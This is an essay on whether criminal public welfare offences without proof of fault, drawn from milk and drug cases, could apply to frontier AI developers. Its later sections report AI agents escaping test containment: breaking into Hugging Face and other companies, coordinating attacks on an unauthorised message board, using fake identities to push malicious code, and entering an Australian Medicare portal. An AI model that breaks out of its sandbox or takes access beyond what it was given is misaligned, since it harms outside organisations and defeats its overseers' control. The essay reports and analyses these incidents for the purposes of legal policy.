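# Whether frontier AI development fits the rationale for public welfare offences

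## What public welfare offences are and how courts have justified them

A public welfare offence is a regulatory crime meant to protect health, safety or welfare, for which the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind. The standard example is the sale of adulterated milk. In Massachusetts from the 1860s, a dealer who sold such milk committed a crime even if he did not know that anyone had tampered with it. Legislatures have since created similar crimes for drugs, liquor, road traffic, housing and factory work, and American judges have given reasons for upholding them. If legislators wanted to punish the companies that build the most capable AI systems for dangerous lapses, without proving that anyone intended or knew of them, food and drug law would be the obvious precedent. Whether it fits depends on the judges' reasons and how they combined them.

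Most crimes require *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which means intention, knowledge, recklessness or, in some crimes, negligence. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the United States Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), compared this requirement to a child's instinctive plea of not having meant it. Public welfare offences impose strict criminal liability, which means that the prosecution does not have to prove fault on at least one element of the offence. In a case about adulterated milk, for example, it must prove that the defendant sold the milk and that the milk was adulterated, but not that the defendant knew this. Larkin (2010) defines strict liability offences more broadly, as crimes that people can commit without intending to break the law, knowing what it is or even being careless about learning it. But ignorance of the law is rarely a defence in ordinary criminal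 cases either. The important difference is in how strict liability treats ignorance of fact. A dealer who honestly believes that his milk is pure cannot use that belief as a defence, whereas a person accused of theft could rely on an honest mistake of fact.

Strict liability also exists in tort, the law of compensation for private wrongs. A manufacturer that is strictly liable in tort pays compensation only after its product injures someone, and it can usually insure against the cost. Public welfare offences, by contrast, are prosecuted by the state and lead to criminal convictions, often when nobody has been injured. Many of them are conduct offences, which are complete when a forbidden act or omission occurs, whereas a result offence such as manslaughter requires a specified harm. Jackson observed that many violations hurt nobody directly and merely create a danger that the law seeks to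 reduce, so the consequences are a matter of luck. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the theory behind the turn to criminal law was that industrialisation caused widespread harms for which no tort system could adequately compensate, so government had to reduce the wrongdoing itself.

### Origins and Sayre's article

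Jackson traced public welfare offences to new kinds of danger. Powerful machines injured factory workers, fast traffic endangered people on the roads, and crowded cities needed new kinds of health rules. Goods travelled further, so a careless supplier of food or drugs could harm people far away. The earliest American case he found dates from 1849, when a Connecticut court allowed a tavernkeeper to be convicted of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard, even though he did not know the buyer was one. The Massachusetts milk cases followed in the 1860s. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan chief justice, explained in 1884 that such laws aim to make people so diligent that violations cannot happen.

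Lawmakers may have chosen criminal law as much for convenience as on principle. *Counting Cases about Milk, Our Most Nearly Perfect Food, 1860-1940* describes legislators and city councils as remarkably casual about how to enforce their milk laws. They often used criminal sanctions because investigators and prosecutors were already there to find violations and file cases, and they typically chose fines over jail. This history makes it less likely that lawmakers began with a theory of crime without fault, and judges supplied much of that theory afterwards.

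Francis Sayre, a law professor at Harvard, gave the category its lasting name in "Public Welfare Offenses", an article of 1933 in the *Columbia Law Review*. He collected the decided cases and sorted them into eight classes:

- illegal sales of liquor
- sales of impure or adulterated food or drugs
- sales of misbranded articles
- violations of narcotics laws
- criminal nuisances
- violations of traffic regulations
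- violations of motor vehicle laws
- violations of general police regulations for the safety, health or well-being of the community

Sayre saw in these cases a shift of concern from the guilt of the individual to the protection of the public, and he proposed two tests for when a court could properly dispense with mens rea. The first is the purpose of the crime. The prosecution should have to prove a guilty mind if the legislature wanted to single out wrongdoers for punishment or correction, but often need not if it wanted to regulate a trade or keep order. The second is the severity of the penalty. Where the penalty is serious, and above all where it includes prison, too much is at stake for the defendant to be convicted without fault.

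Sayre's endorsement was therefore limited. A paper from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, quotes his warning that extending the doctrine to true crimes would "sap the vitality of the criminal law". The same paper suggests that he may have contributed to the growth he feared by leaving "public welfare offense" undefined and reporting that such crimes were spreading rapidly, which made each new one look less objectionable. The narcotics class already fit his penalty test poorly, as the first of the leading Supreme Court cases shows.

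### Four Supreme Court cases

*United States v. Balint* (1922) concerned the Narcotic Act of 1914, which made it unlawful to sell opium or coca products without a written order on a form issued by the tax authorities. Prosecutors charged Balint and others with selling derivatives of both drugs without the form. The trial court dismissed the indictment because it did not allege that the sellers knew what the substances were. The Supreme Court reversed, in an opinion by Chief Justice William Howard Taft. He wrote that the common law had generally required knowledge, but that whether a statutory crime required it depended on what Congress intended. He read the Act as a means of closely supervising the drug trade by requiring every dealer to find out at his own peril whether the Act covered his goods.

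Taft then gave the reason later courts have repeated most often. Congress, he wrote, had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the evil of exposing innocent buyers to the drug, and had preferred to protect the buyers. He thought Congress had probably also considered that the seller could find out what he was selling and that knowledge is hard to prove. Taft cited no debate or committee report; he inferred the weighing from the design of the statute. No lawyer appeared for the defendants, so he decided the case after hearing only the government's side.

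The next case moved liability from the seller to the person in charge. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts, although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) upheld the conviction. He wrote that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protected people in matters that modern industry had put "largely beyond self-protection", and that such legislation placed the risk on a person who might be innocent but stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". He acknowledged the hardship but said Congress preferred to impose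 it on people who could at least learn the rules before joining the trade, rather than on a wholly helpless public.

Frankfurter could point to the Act's exemption for dealers who held a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods complied, which gave cautious firms an easy way to protect themselves. He declined to say which employees stood in a responsible relation to a violation, and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries. Four justices dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Dotterweich*. Justice Frank Murphy's dissent began from the principle that guilt is personal. He argued that a public health purpose did not entitle judges to convict an officer who had neither taken part in the violation nor known of it, unless Congress had clearly said so.

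Nine years later, *Morissette* set a limit. While hunting deer on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, Morissette found heaps of rusting practice-bomb casings. He took three tons of them in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He said he had thought they were abandoned. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly converting government property, and the trial judge told the jury that his belief was no defence. Relying on *Balint*, the government argued that the crime did not require intent because Congress had not mentioned it.

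Jackson rejected the argument. The result was unanimous, and the case became important beyond the dispute over scrap metal. Theft was an old common law crime, and American courts had always required intent for it. When Congress put such a crime into a statute without mentioning intent, it could safely assume that judges would supply the usual requirement. The offence in *Balint* was new and had no such history. Jackson also found Taft's reasoning circular. Taft had said that courts may drop the mental element where it would obstruct the statute's purpose, but requiring proof of intent obstructs any statute if one assumes from the start that its purpose was to convict without it.

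Jackson gave the fullest version of the rationale in the four opinions when he explained why *Balint* was nevertheless right on its facts. He reasoned that goods sold widely can cause widespread harm. Someone who breaks such a rule unintentionally could usually have prevented the violation with no more care and effort than society may demand of a person who took on those responsibilities. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does no grave damage to reputation.

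The last case tested the rationale against a very large organisation, Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to its president, Park, about insanitary conditions in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved but rodents were still getting at the food. The company pleaded guilty. Park told the jury that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. He said that after the FDA's letter about Baltimore he had learned that a vice president was dealing with the problem, and saw nothing more useful he could have done. On cross-examination he conceded that the same people, apart from the divisional vice president, were responsible for sanitation in both cities.

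The jury convicted him. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the prosecution had not had to prove any "wrongful action" by Park himself, but Chief Justice Warren Burger (1975) restored the conviction in *United States v. Park*. Burger held that the prosecution makes out its case by showing that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. Under this rule, which lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can be guilty of a public welfare offence without having taken part in the violation or known of it. Burger conceded that the duty of foresight was demanding and perhaps onerous, but he thought the public was entitled to expect it from people who voluntarily took positions of authority in businesses that affect public health.

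The Act did not, however, demand what was "objectively impossible", so an officer could argue in his defence that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. He would have to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. This defence is narrower than due diligence, which acquits defendants who prove that they took all reasonable care, because an officer who took all reasonable care may still have had the power to prevent the violation.

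### The argument in four premises

No single opinion contains the whole justification, but the four together supply an argument of this form:

1. **Wide distribution.** The trade reaches many people, so one lapse can endanger many of them.
2. **A helpless public.** Those people cannot detect or avoid the danger for themselves.
3. **A modest penalty.** The punishment is light and a conviction carries little stigma.
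4. **A chosen trade.** The defendant entered a trade that the law regulates, and can prevent violations with reasonable exertion.

Courts have concluded that the state may convict people of public welfare offences without proving fault. Requiring proof of fault lets some careless dealers escape because prosecutors cannot show what was in their minds, but dropping the requirement means convicting some dealers who did nothing blameworthy. Courts justify dropping it by giving reasons to think that the escapes are worse than the mistaken convictions.

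When a product is widely distributed, each violation that goes unpunished can harm more people. In *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), decided the same year as *Dotterweich*, the Third Circuit held that Congress has a justifiable basis for dropping mens rea where an offence can cause widespread injury and where having to prove guilty knowledge would make enforcement difficult or impossible. Scale alone does little to justify dropping mens rea, since a large fraud also reaches thousands of people and prosecutors still have to prove that the fraudster meant to deceive.

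The public's helplessness bears on who should carry the risk when neither side is to blame. The buyer Taft described could not tell what was in the packet, but the seller could find out. The consumers Frankfurter described were in the same position. The argument depends on the supplier being better able than the customer to check the goods. It would lose most of its force if customers could inspect them just as easily, and it would also be weaker if neither side could find out what they contained.

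A modest penalty answers one objection to convicting people without proof of fault, because a mistaken conviction does less damage when it brings only a small fine and little harm to reputation. It does not provide a positive reason to drop the fault requirement. In 1918 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, upheld moderate fines for unintended breaches of a labour law but expressly left open whether the state could imprison people for such breaches.

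The premise that the defendant chose the trade matters more to the moral argument than the other premises, and it contains two claims. One is about fairness. A person who enters a regulated business accepts its burdens and has notice that rules exist. Later cases on acid (*International Minerals*, 1971), hand grenades (*Freed*, 1971) and rifles (*Staples*, 1994) concern when owning a dangerous thing counts as that kind of notice. The other claim is about capacity. If reasonable exertion usually prevents a violation, then most people who commit one have been careless, and the prosecution is excused from proving something that is probably true. Burger came close to saying so when he wrote that a responsible share in a violation "imports some measure of blameworthiness". But a company may knowingly enter a heavily regulated business and then find that nobody in the business knows how to prevent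 a certain kind of failure. Its violation would then be poor evidence of carelessness, and only the fairness claim would be left to justify the conviction.

### Checklist or weights

If every premise must hold, one clear failure defeats the argument, so a crime with a heavy penalty could never qualify. If the premises are weighed together, a heavier penalty might be acceptable when the danger is grave enough and the public is helpless enough against it. Frontier AI could qualify under one reading but not the other.

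Jackson declined to provide a checklist for public welfare offences. He knew of no court that had drawn a precise line between crimes that require a mental element and crimes that do not, and he attempted "no closed definition". He also qualified the features he described, writing that defendants can "usually" prevent the violation and that penalties are "commonly" small.

The nearest thing to a list came from Harry Blackmun, a future Supreme Court justice who was then on a federal appeal court, in *Holdridge v. United States* (1960). The case concerned protesters who had gone back onto a military site after officers had removed them. The textbook section *General Principles* gives his five factors, which may overcome the presumption that a crime requires fault:

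- the crime does not derive from the common law
- a mens rea requirement would undermine an evident legislative policy
- the standard is reasonable, and the law can properly expect people to meet it
- the penalty is small
- a conviction does not gravely besmirch the defendant

H2O's *Public Welfare Offenses (Sayre)*, a casebook introduction, lists nearly the same five factors as *Holdridge*, as features that later commentators found in the category. The *Holdridge* factors only partly match the four premises. Penalty and stigma are separate factors, and the requirement that the standard be reasonable corresponds to the claim about capacity in the premise about a chosen trade. Wide distribution and a helpless public are not among the factors, and can enter only as reasons for the legislative policy. The factor of common law origin, which decided *Morissette*, has no counterpart among the premises.

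Courts have not treated the factors as a checklist. *General Principles* warns that judges apply them inconsistently and that the outcome is often hard to predict. *Balint* itself would fail the penalty factor, because the offence carried up to five years in prison. *Punishment Without Culpability*, a critique of the doctrine, points out that Taft mentioned neither that maximum nor that the crime was a felony. Frankfurter mentioned the five years in *Dotterweich* but still cited *Balint* with approval. In *Greenbaum*, the Third Circuit said that offences without mens rea need not involve less moral turpitude. A light sentence is not enough to remove the need for fault either. Morissette faced two months in prison or a $200 fine, and Jackson still required the prosecution to prove intent.

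Courts weigh several factors when deciding whether an offence requires a mental element, but they apply two fixed rules. A crime that comes from the common law keeps its mental element unless the legislature clearly removes it, and a defendant who had no power to prevent the violation cannot be convicted, at least under the food and drug statute in *Park*. The weight given to scale, the public's helplessness, penalty and stigma varies by case. The first rule clearly would not apply to a new offence of releasing an AI model without the required tests, since nothing like it existed before. An offence of causing deaths with a model would be much more like manslaughter, so Jackson's reasoning would favour keeping the mental element.

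Another reason to treat the premises as weights is that the practical question for AI is mostly whether legislators would have good enough reasons to create a crime without fault, and such reasons come in degrees. The four cases interpreted statutes in which Congress had written nothing about intent. A legislature that wanted an AI crime without fault could write that into the statute, and judges would not have to infer whether intent was required. Taft also held that punishing someone who did not know the relevant facts is compatible with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

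### What a frontier developer does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their work includes three kinds of act that a criminal statute might address, which do not always happen in sequence.

Engineers first train the model by running very large quantities of text, code and other material through a network of numerical parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model predicts the material well. Further training rewards the model for giving useful answers, completing tasks and refusing dangerous requests. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it. In some of the training, the model may work as an AI agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as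 a browser or a command line. A fault in the surrounding controls can then let the model affect outside systems before the developer has finished building it.

Internal use means running a model inside the company for testing, training or research, whether or not it is later released. Employees may have the model write software, look for security flaws or help build its successor. No customer is involved at this stage, but the model may already be more capable than any on the market.

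Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the parameters on its own computers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the parameters, which lets anyone copy, run and alter the model. The developer cannot take back such an open-weight model. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document listing the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and the safeguards they trigger.

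As of October 2026, no United States criminal law appears to punish the training, internal use or release of a frontier model in itself without requiring proof of fault. California's frontier AI statute of 2025 enforces its transparency duties with civil penalties. The main federal computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can apply when someone uses a model to break into other people's systems, but each of its offences requires a knowing or intentional act. Existing public welfare offences could apply to a developer in limited cases. The food and drug statute applied in *Dotterweich* and *Park* also covers medical devices, so a company that marketed a model as a diagnostic device could commit an offence without a guilty mind by shipping an adulterated or misbranded device. The same company could train and release a far more capable general-purpose model without coming under that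 statute.

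## Mass distribution, and harm that happens before release

Wide distribution strengthens the case for public welfare offences because a single mistake can reach many buyers. If a drug company mixes up two labels, every bottle in the batch is affected. The expected harm from a lapse is roughly the chance that it hurts any one buyer multiplied by the number of buyers, so even a small chance can justify strict rules in a large trade.

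The buyers are also scattered. Each may lose little, may not connect an illness with a particular bottle, and may never hear that anyone else fell ill, so few will sue. A public prosecutor can act for all of them at once, and can bring a case over the condition of the goods before anyone has traced an injury to them.

Large suppliers also divide up the work, which makes guilty knowledge hard to prove. The packer, the chemist and the manager who sets the testing budget each know part of what happened. In a company the size of Acme Markets, a prosecutor might easily prove that a warehouse was filthy and still fail to prove that any one person knew how bad it was. The same problem can arise in a business with few customers, which matters for AI because developers run models internally as well as selling access to them.

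### Released models

Models on sale to the public clearly count as widely distributed. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, by the company's count, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. These figures count users of the product, many of whom don't have OpenAI's most powerful tools. In December, only paying customers were offered "dots", personal agents that browse websites and can sign in to a user's accounts. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is still a mass market.

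At this scale, even a rare failure can cause many serious harms. Suppose 1.2 billion people each send ten messages a week, and one message in 100 million leads to serious harm. Across 12 billion weekly messages, the model would cause 120 serious harms a week, or more than 6,000 a year. Both rates are invented for illustration and are not estimates of how often ChatGPT hurts people.

At that failure rate, a developer that tested a million typical messages before release would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm. A defect too rare for ordinary testing to find can therefore injure people regularly once the model is widely used. This strengthens the case for regulating developers, but it also makes it harder to infer from an injury that the developer was careless.

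Scale also affects which kind of offence would be fair. A rival with a hundredth of the users and the same failure rate would cause about one serious harm a week. If every harm were a crime, the larger company would commit a hundred times as many crimes despite taking the same care. A conduct offence, such as releasing a model without a required test, avoids this problem because the company commits it once, however many people use the model.

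A weekly average also doesn't show that many of the harms could arrive at once. An inspector who finds bad milk at one farm learns little about the milk at the next, but everyone who uses a given model is using copies of the same parameters, so a defect can affect anyone who sends the kind of request that triggers it. In the example, an update that increased the failure rate to one in a million would raise the number of harms to 12,000 a week, spread across every country where people use the product. Real failures would be less uniform, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and companies usually run several models at once. They would still be correlated, though, and correlated failures can do a great deal of damage before anyone sees the pattern.

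The same feature makes the damage easier to stop. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for everyone in one step, while a dairy cannot do that with milk customers have already taken home.

The reasoning about distribution applies especially strongly to open-weight models. A food company can recall a bad batch and expect to get much of it back, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model can't recall it and doesn't know everyone who has a copy.

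Responsibility for the harm is also harder to assign. If one person removes a published model's safeguards and another uses the altered copy to hurt somebody, the developer is in much the same position as a drug maker whose product a dealer later adulterated. An offence aimed at the developer would have to concern publication itself, such as publishing before completing required tests, and leave later misuse to other laws.

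### Intrusions during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. Developers run these tests, called evaluations, to find out how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it will need. They often switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI had set up the AI agents in these tests to work without access to the internet or to one another, but the agents got past both restrictions.

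Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also got into an application on another company's cloud service and, later in the month, took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model behind most of this was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not intend to release. None of OpenAI's customers lost data.

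Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but OpenAI set the dates covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, so the numbers are best read as good estimates.

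The intrusion also shows that failures can be correlated before a model has any customers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those that looked for ways to cheat had been assigned impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Copies of the same model met the same kind of obstacle in separate runs, responded in similar ways, and then made matters worse by sharing what they found.

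After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model then got further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

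Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes the company's statement, and NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what the model had done. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, which became public on 18 September after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said it had seen no need to disclose the break-ins because the model did no damage and stopped once it discovered the mistake.

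Anthropic, Meta and Google had used the same contractor, Irregular, to run these tests. In each case the test environment had an internet connection it was not supposed to have. A lapse at one supplier affected three developers, much as a bad ingredient from one wholesaler can end up in several brands of food.

Internal use can also affect outsiders without any break-in. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a Claude model that Anthropic had set to perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In July, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached an officer, but the website's owners had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's work, just as Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's.

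### Selling a product or containing a hazard

None of these harms required anyone to buy a product. An offence triggered by putting goods into commerce would therefore not cover them, even if it required no guilty mind. Dotterweich's crime depended on shipments of drugs across state lines. Park was charged over food that was still in a warehouse, but Acme was holding it for sale. A company that never means to release a research prototype is not holding it for sale.

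Some developers might also be selling the model that escaped during a test, but an offence about the condition of goods would cover the product as sold, not how the developer ran the model in testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases, and OpenAI says those on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. If they are right, a company could sell a product that met every standard while running the same model dangerously in its own tests.

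The obstacle is how the offence describes the forbidden act. Congress could probably still use its constitutional power over interstate commerce to regulate these tests, since the intrusions crossed computer networks and hit businesses. But it would have to forbid something other than supplying a bad product.

Laws on dangerous substances, by contrast, can make it a crime to keep explosives without prescribed precautions, whether or not the owner plans to sell them. In *Freed*, the hand grenade case, the charge was possession. Anthropic's account of its own tests fits this pattern well, since it describes running a model without the usual safeguards as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". An offence of running a sufficiently capable model without prescribed containment could have applied to all four companies if the rules covered the controls that failed. The offence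 would also be complete before any agent reached an outside system, so prosecutors could act before anyone was harmed.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing criminal offence squarely fits what happened at Hugging Face. He would define deployment to include internal use, though he opposes strict criminal liability for the resulting harm. His definition deals with the gap between sale and use, but it would not by itself settle who counts as the person keeping the hazard. Irregular provided the test environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so both it and the developers had some control over the danger. In another incident that summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model used fake identities to try to get malicious code approved by a real software maintainer.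 The law would have to decide whether the developer, the tester or both had to provide containment.

Open-weight models would make this even harder. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its agents. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a model that poses the same hazard. A law limited to frontier developers would miss some of the people running dangerous models, but extending it to everyone who runs one would take it far beyond a small industry of specialists.

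The comparison with a substance has limits too, because acid is corrosive whoever owns it, while a model's danger depends partly on what tools it has, what it can connect to and what its operators ask it to do. The three Claude models in Anthropic's review also behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. One continued, one reasoned its way back to thinking that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they are enough to show that a legislature could not simply list "AI models" alongside dynamite. It would need a way to decide which models require containment, and in what conditions.

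### How much of the premise survives

If an offence covers internal use, the danger depends on how many copies the developer runs and how many outside systems they can reach, not on the number of customers. One lapse can still affect many people, because a platform like Hugging Face serves many other developers. But the harm disclosed so far is modest. The companies' accounts of the break-ins described here add up to nine outside organisations or services, or fewer if any is counted twice, excluding the Australian Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious software may include other victims. Even so, a legislator could not point to thousands of injured people, as one could after a bad batch of medicine.

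The doctrine also covers conduct that injures nobody and involves no sale. Jackson accepted that many violations create only a danger, and Sayre's classes included traffic offences, which involve no distribution. A speeding driver endangers strangers by using a fast machine among them, which comes closer to what happened in these tests than the sale of milk does. But there are millions of drivers, and courts can't examine what each of them knew. Only a few companies build frontier models, so prosecutors could investigate each serious lapse properly and would have less need to avoid questions about fault.

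The argument about scattered victims holds only in part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Other victims were more like a shopper who cannot trace an illness. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and Irregular did not alert Google to the May intrusions until late July. The state also cannot count on a victim to sue. According to Slabe, Hugging Face instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry.

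The difficulty of proving what people knew is the part of the rationale that applies best to frontier AI, as OpenAI's own reports show. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. By 5 July, the company had found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an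 earlier response.

A prosecutor would struggle to prove from this record that a particular executive knew of the danger, because the people who saw the warnings were not always the people running the response. There would be much more evidence to support a charge that required only proof of the company's carelessness. The episode is therefore a good reason to stop requiring proof of knowledge, but a much weaker one to stop requiring proof of any fault.

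## Whether the public can protect itself

Courts have dropped the fault requirement partly because the people at risk could not protect themselves. When people can protect themselves, the state has less reason to risk convicting a careful company. Frontier AI endangers very different people and organisations, from someone who asks a chatbot about a rash to a government agency that has never bought anything from the developer. Some can protect themselves much better than others.

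### What helplessness means

In *Dotterweich*, Frankfurter called the public "wholly helpless". He did not say why, but the likely reason is that customers cannot tell by looking at a bottle of pills whether the label is right.

Frankfurter contrasted the public with drug shippers, who could at least learn the rules. Taft said in *Balint* that sellers could also find out about the goods. The difference matters for AI because a developer can always read a statute but may not be able to find out everything about its model.

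A person who buys mislabelled medicine is helpless in three ways. He cannot detect the danger. He cannot easily avoid it, because he needs medicine and has to buy it. And he may have no adequate remedy afterwards, since he would have to trace his illness to the medicine and then pay for a lawsuit. These three problems don't always occur together. People who live beside a smoky factory can see the danger but still have to breathe the air. Helplessness also doesn't have to be total. In *United States v. Wiesenfeld Warehouse Company* (1964), the Supreme Court said only that food and drug laws protect people who "might be unable to protect themselves".

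### Ordinary users

People who use a chatbot get more warning than people who buy pills. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, users accept that answers may be wrong and agree to check them. Users can easily catch many errors, such as a wrong date, whereas hardly anyone can test a pill at home. But people often ask a model about things they don't understand, hoping to avoid consulting an expert, and then they can't judge the answer without one. They also can't check how well the developer tested the model, or whether a recent update made it less safe. With a personal agent, the user may notice a mistake only after the agent has sent an email or paid a bill.

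Most users can avoid much of the danger by not using the product, or by refusing to give an agent their passwords. A chatbot is not a necessity, as insulin is for a diabetic. Users are therefore less helpless than the consumers Frankfurter described. However, people who don't understand the risk are less able to protect themselves this way, and OpenAI accepts users as young as 13 with a parent's permission.

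OpenAI's terms, as written, give users poor remedies. The terms cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users must take most disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they cannot join a class action.

The cap applies only as far as the law allows, however, and some people have sued over serious harm. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* describes lawsuits against chatbot companies by the families of at least two teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. A user with a grave injury may therefore have a real claim,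 but someone who loses a few hundred dollars has little reason to sue.

### Business customers

Large companies that buy access to a model are much less helpless. They can test it on their own work before relying on it, limit what it can access and monitor what it does. OpenAI's *Service Terms* let ChatGPT Enterprise administrators see logs of how their staff use it. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends contracts that list which systems an agent may enter and when a person must approve its next step. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* suggests adding audit rights and broader promises of compensation, as in contracts for outsourcing work to people. It is hard to describe a bank as helpless if it could get such terms but gives an agent unrestricted access to its payment system.

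These are lawyers' recommendations, though, and standard contracts give customers less protection. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses the model's output and must cover OpenAI's costs if an application it built on the model leads to a third-party claim. OpenAI's liability generally cannot exceed what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include gross negligence.

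Meta's new Commercial Terms, effective from 30 October 2026, make business customers responsible for AI errors, according to *Meta's New Commercial Terms* in The National Law Review. A business that disagrees with the terms has to stop using Meta's products commercially, which the article describes as unrealistic for most organisations. In Britain, too, suppliers of AI agents typically leave customers with the risk of bad output, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*.

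Under food and drug law, a supplier's guaranty protected resellers from prosecution. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually gets no such promise about how the model will behave, and may instead have to compensate the supplier.

Contracts like these cannot bind a prosecutor, so they do not move criminal liability from the developer to the customer. But they leave customers with most of the loss, which gives the developer less financial reason to prevent it.

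Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* reports that businesses that build agents on other companies' models also complain that they cannot see the training data, test every result or negotiate the terms. These businesses are trying to limit what they promise their own customers, so they have an interest in sounding powerless. But a small firm that buys a finished agent probably has even less chance to test it or negotiate the terms.

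### People who never dealt with the developer

An intrusion in Australia shows how little some outsiders can do to protect themselves. In June 2026, as part of its internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, it then got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

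The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June. OpenAI learnt of it in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack, but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, when it emailed a publicly available address. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that the response was "not good enough".

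Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. If he is right, an agency with its own cybersecurity staff might never have learned of the intrusion.

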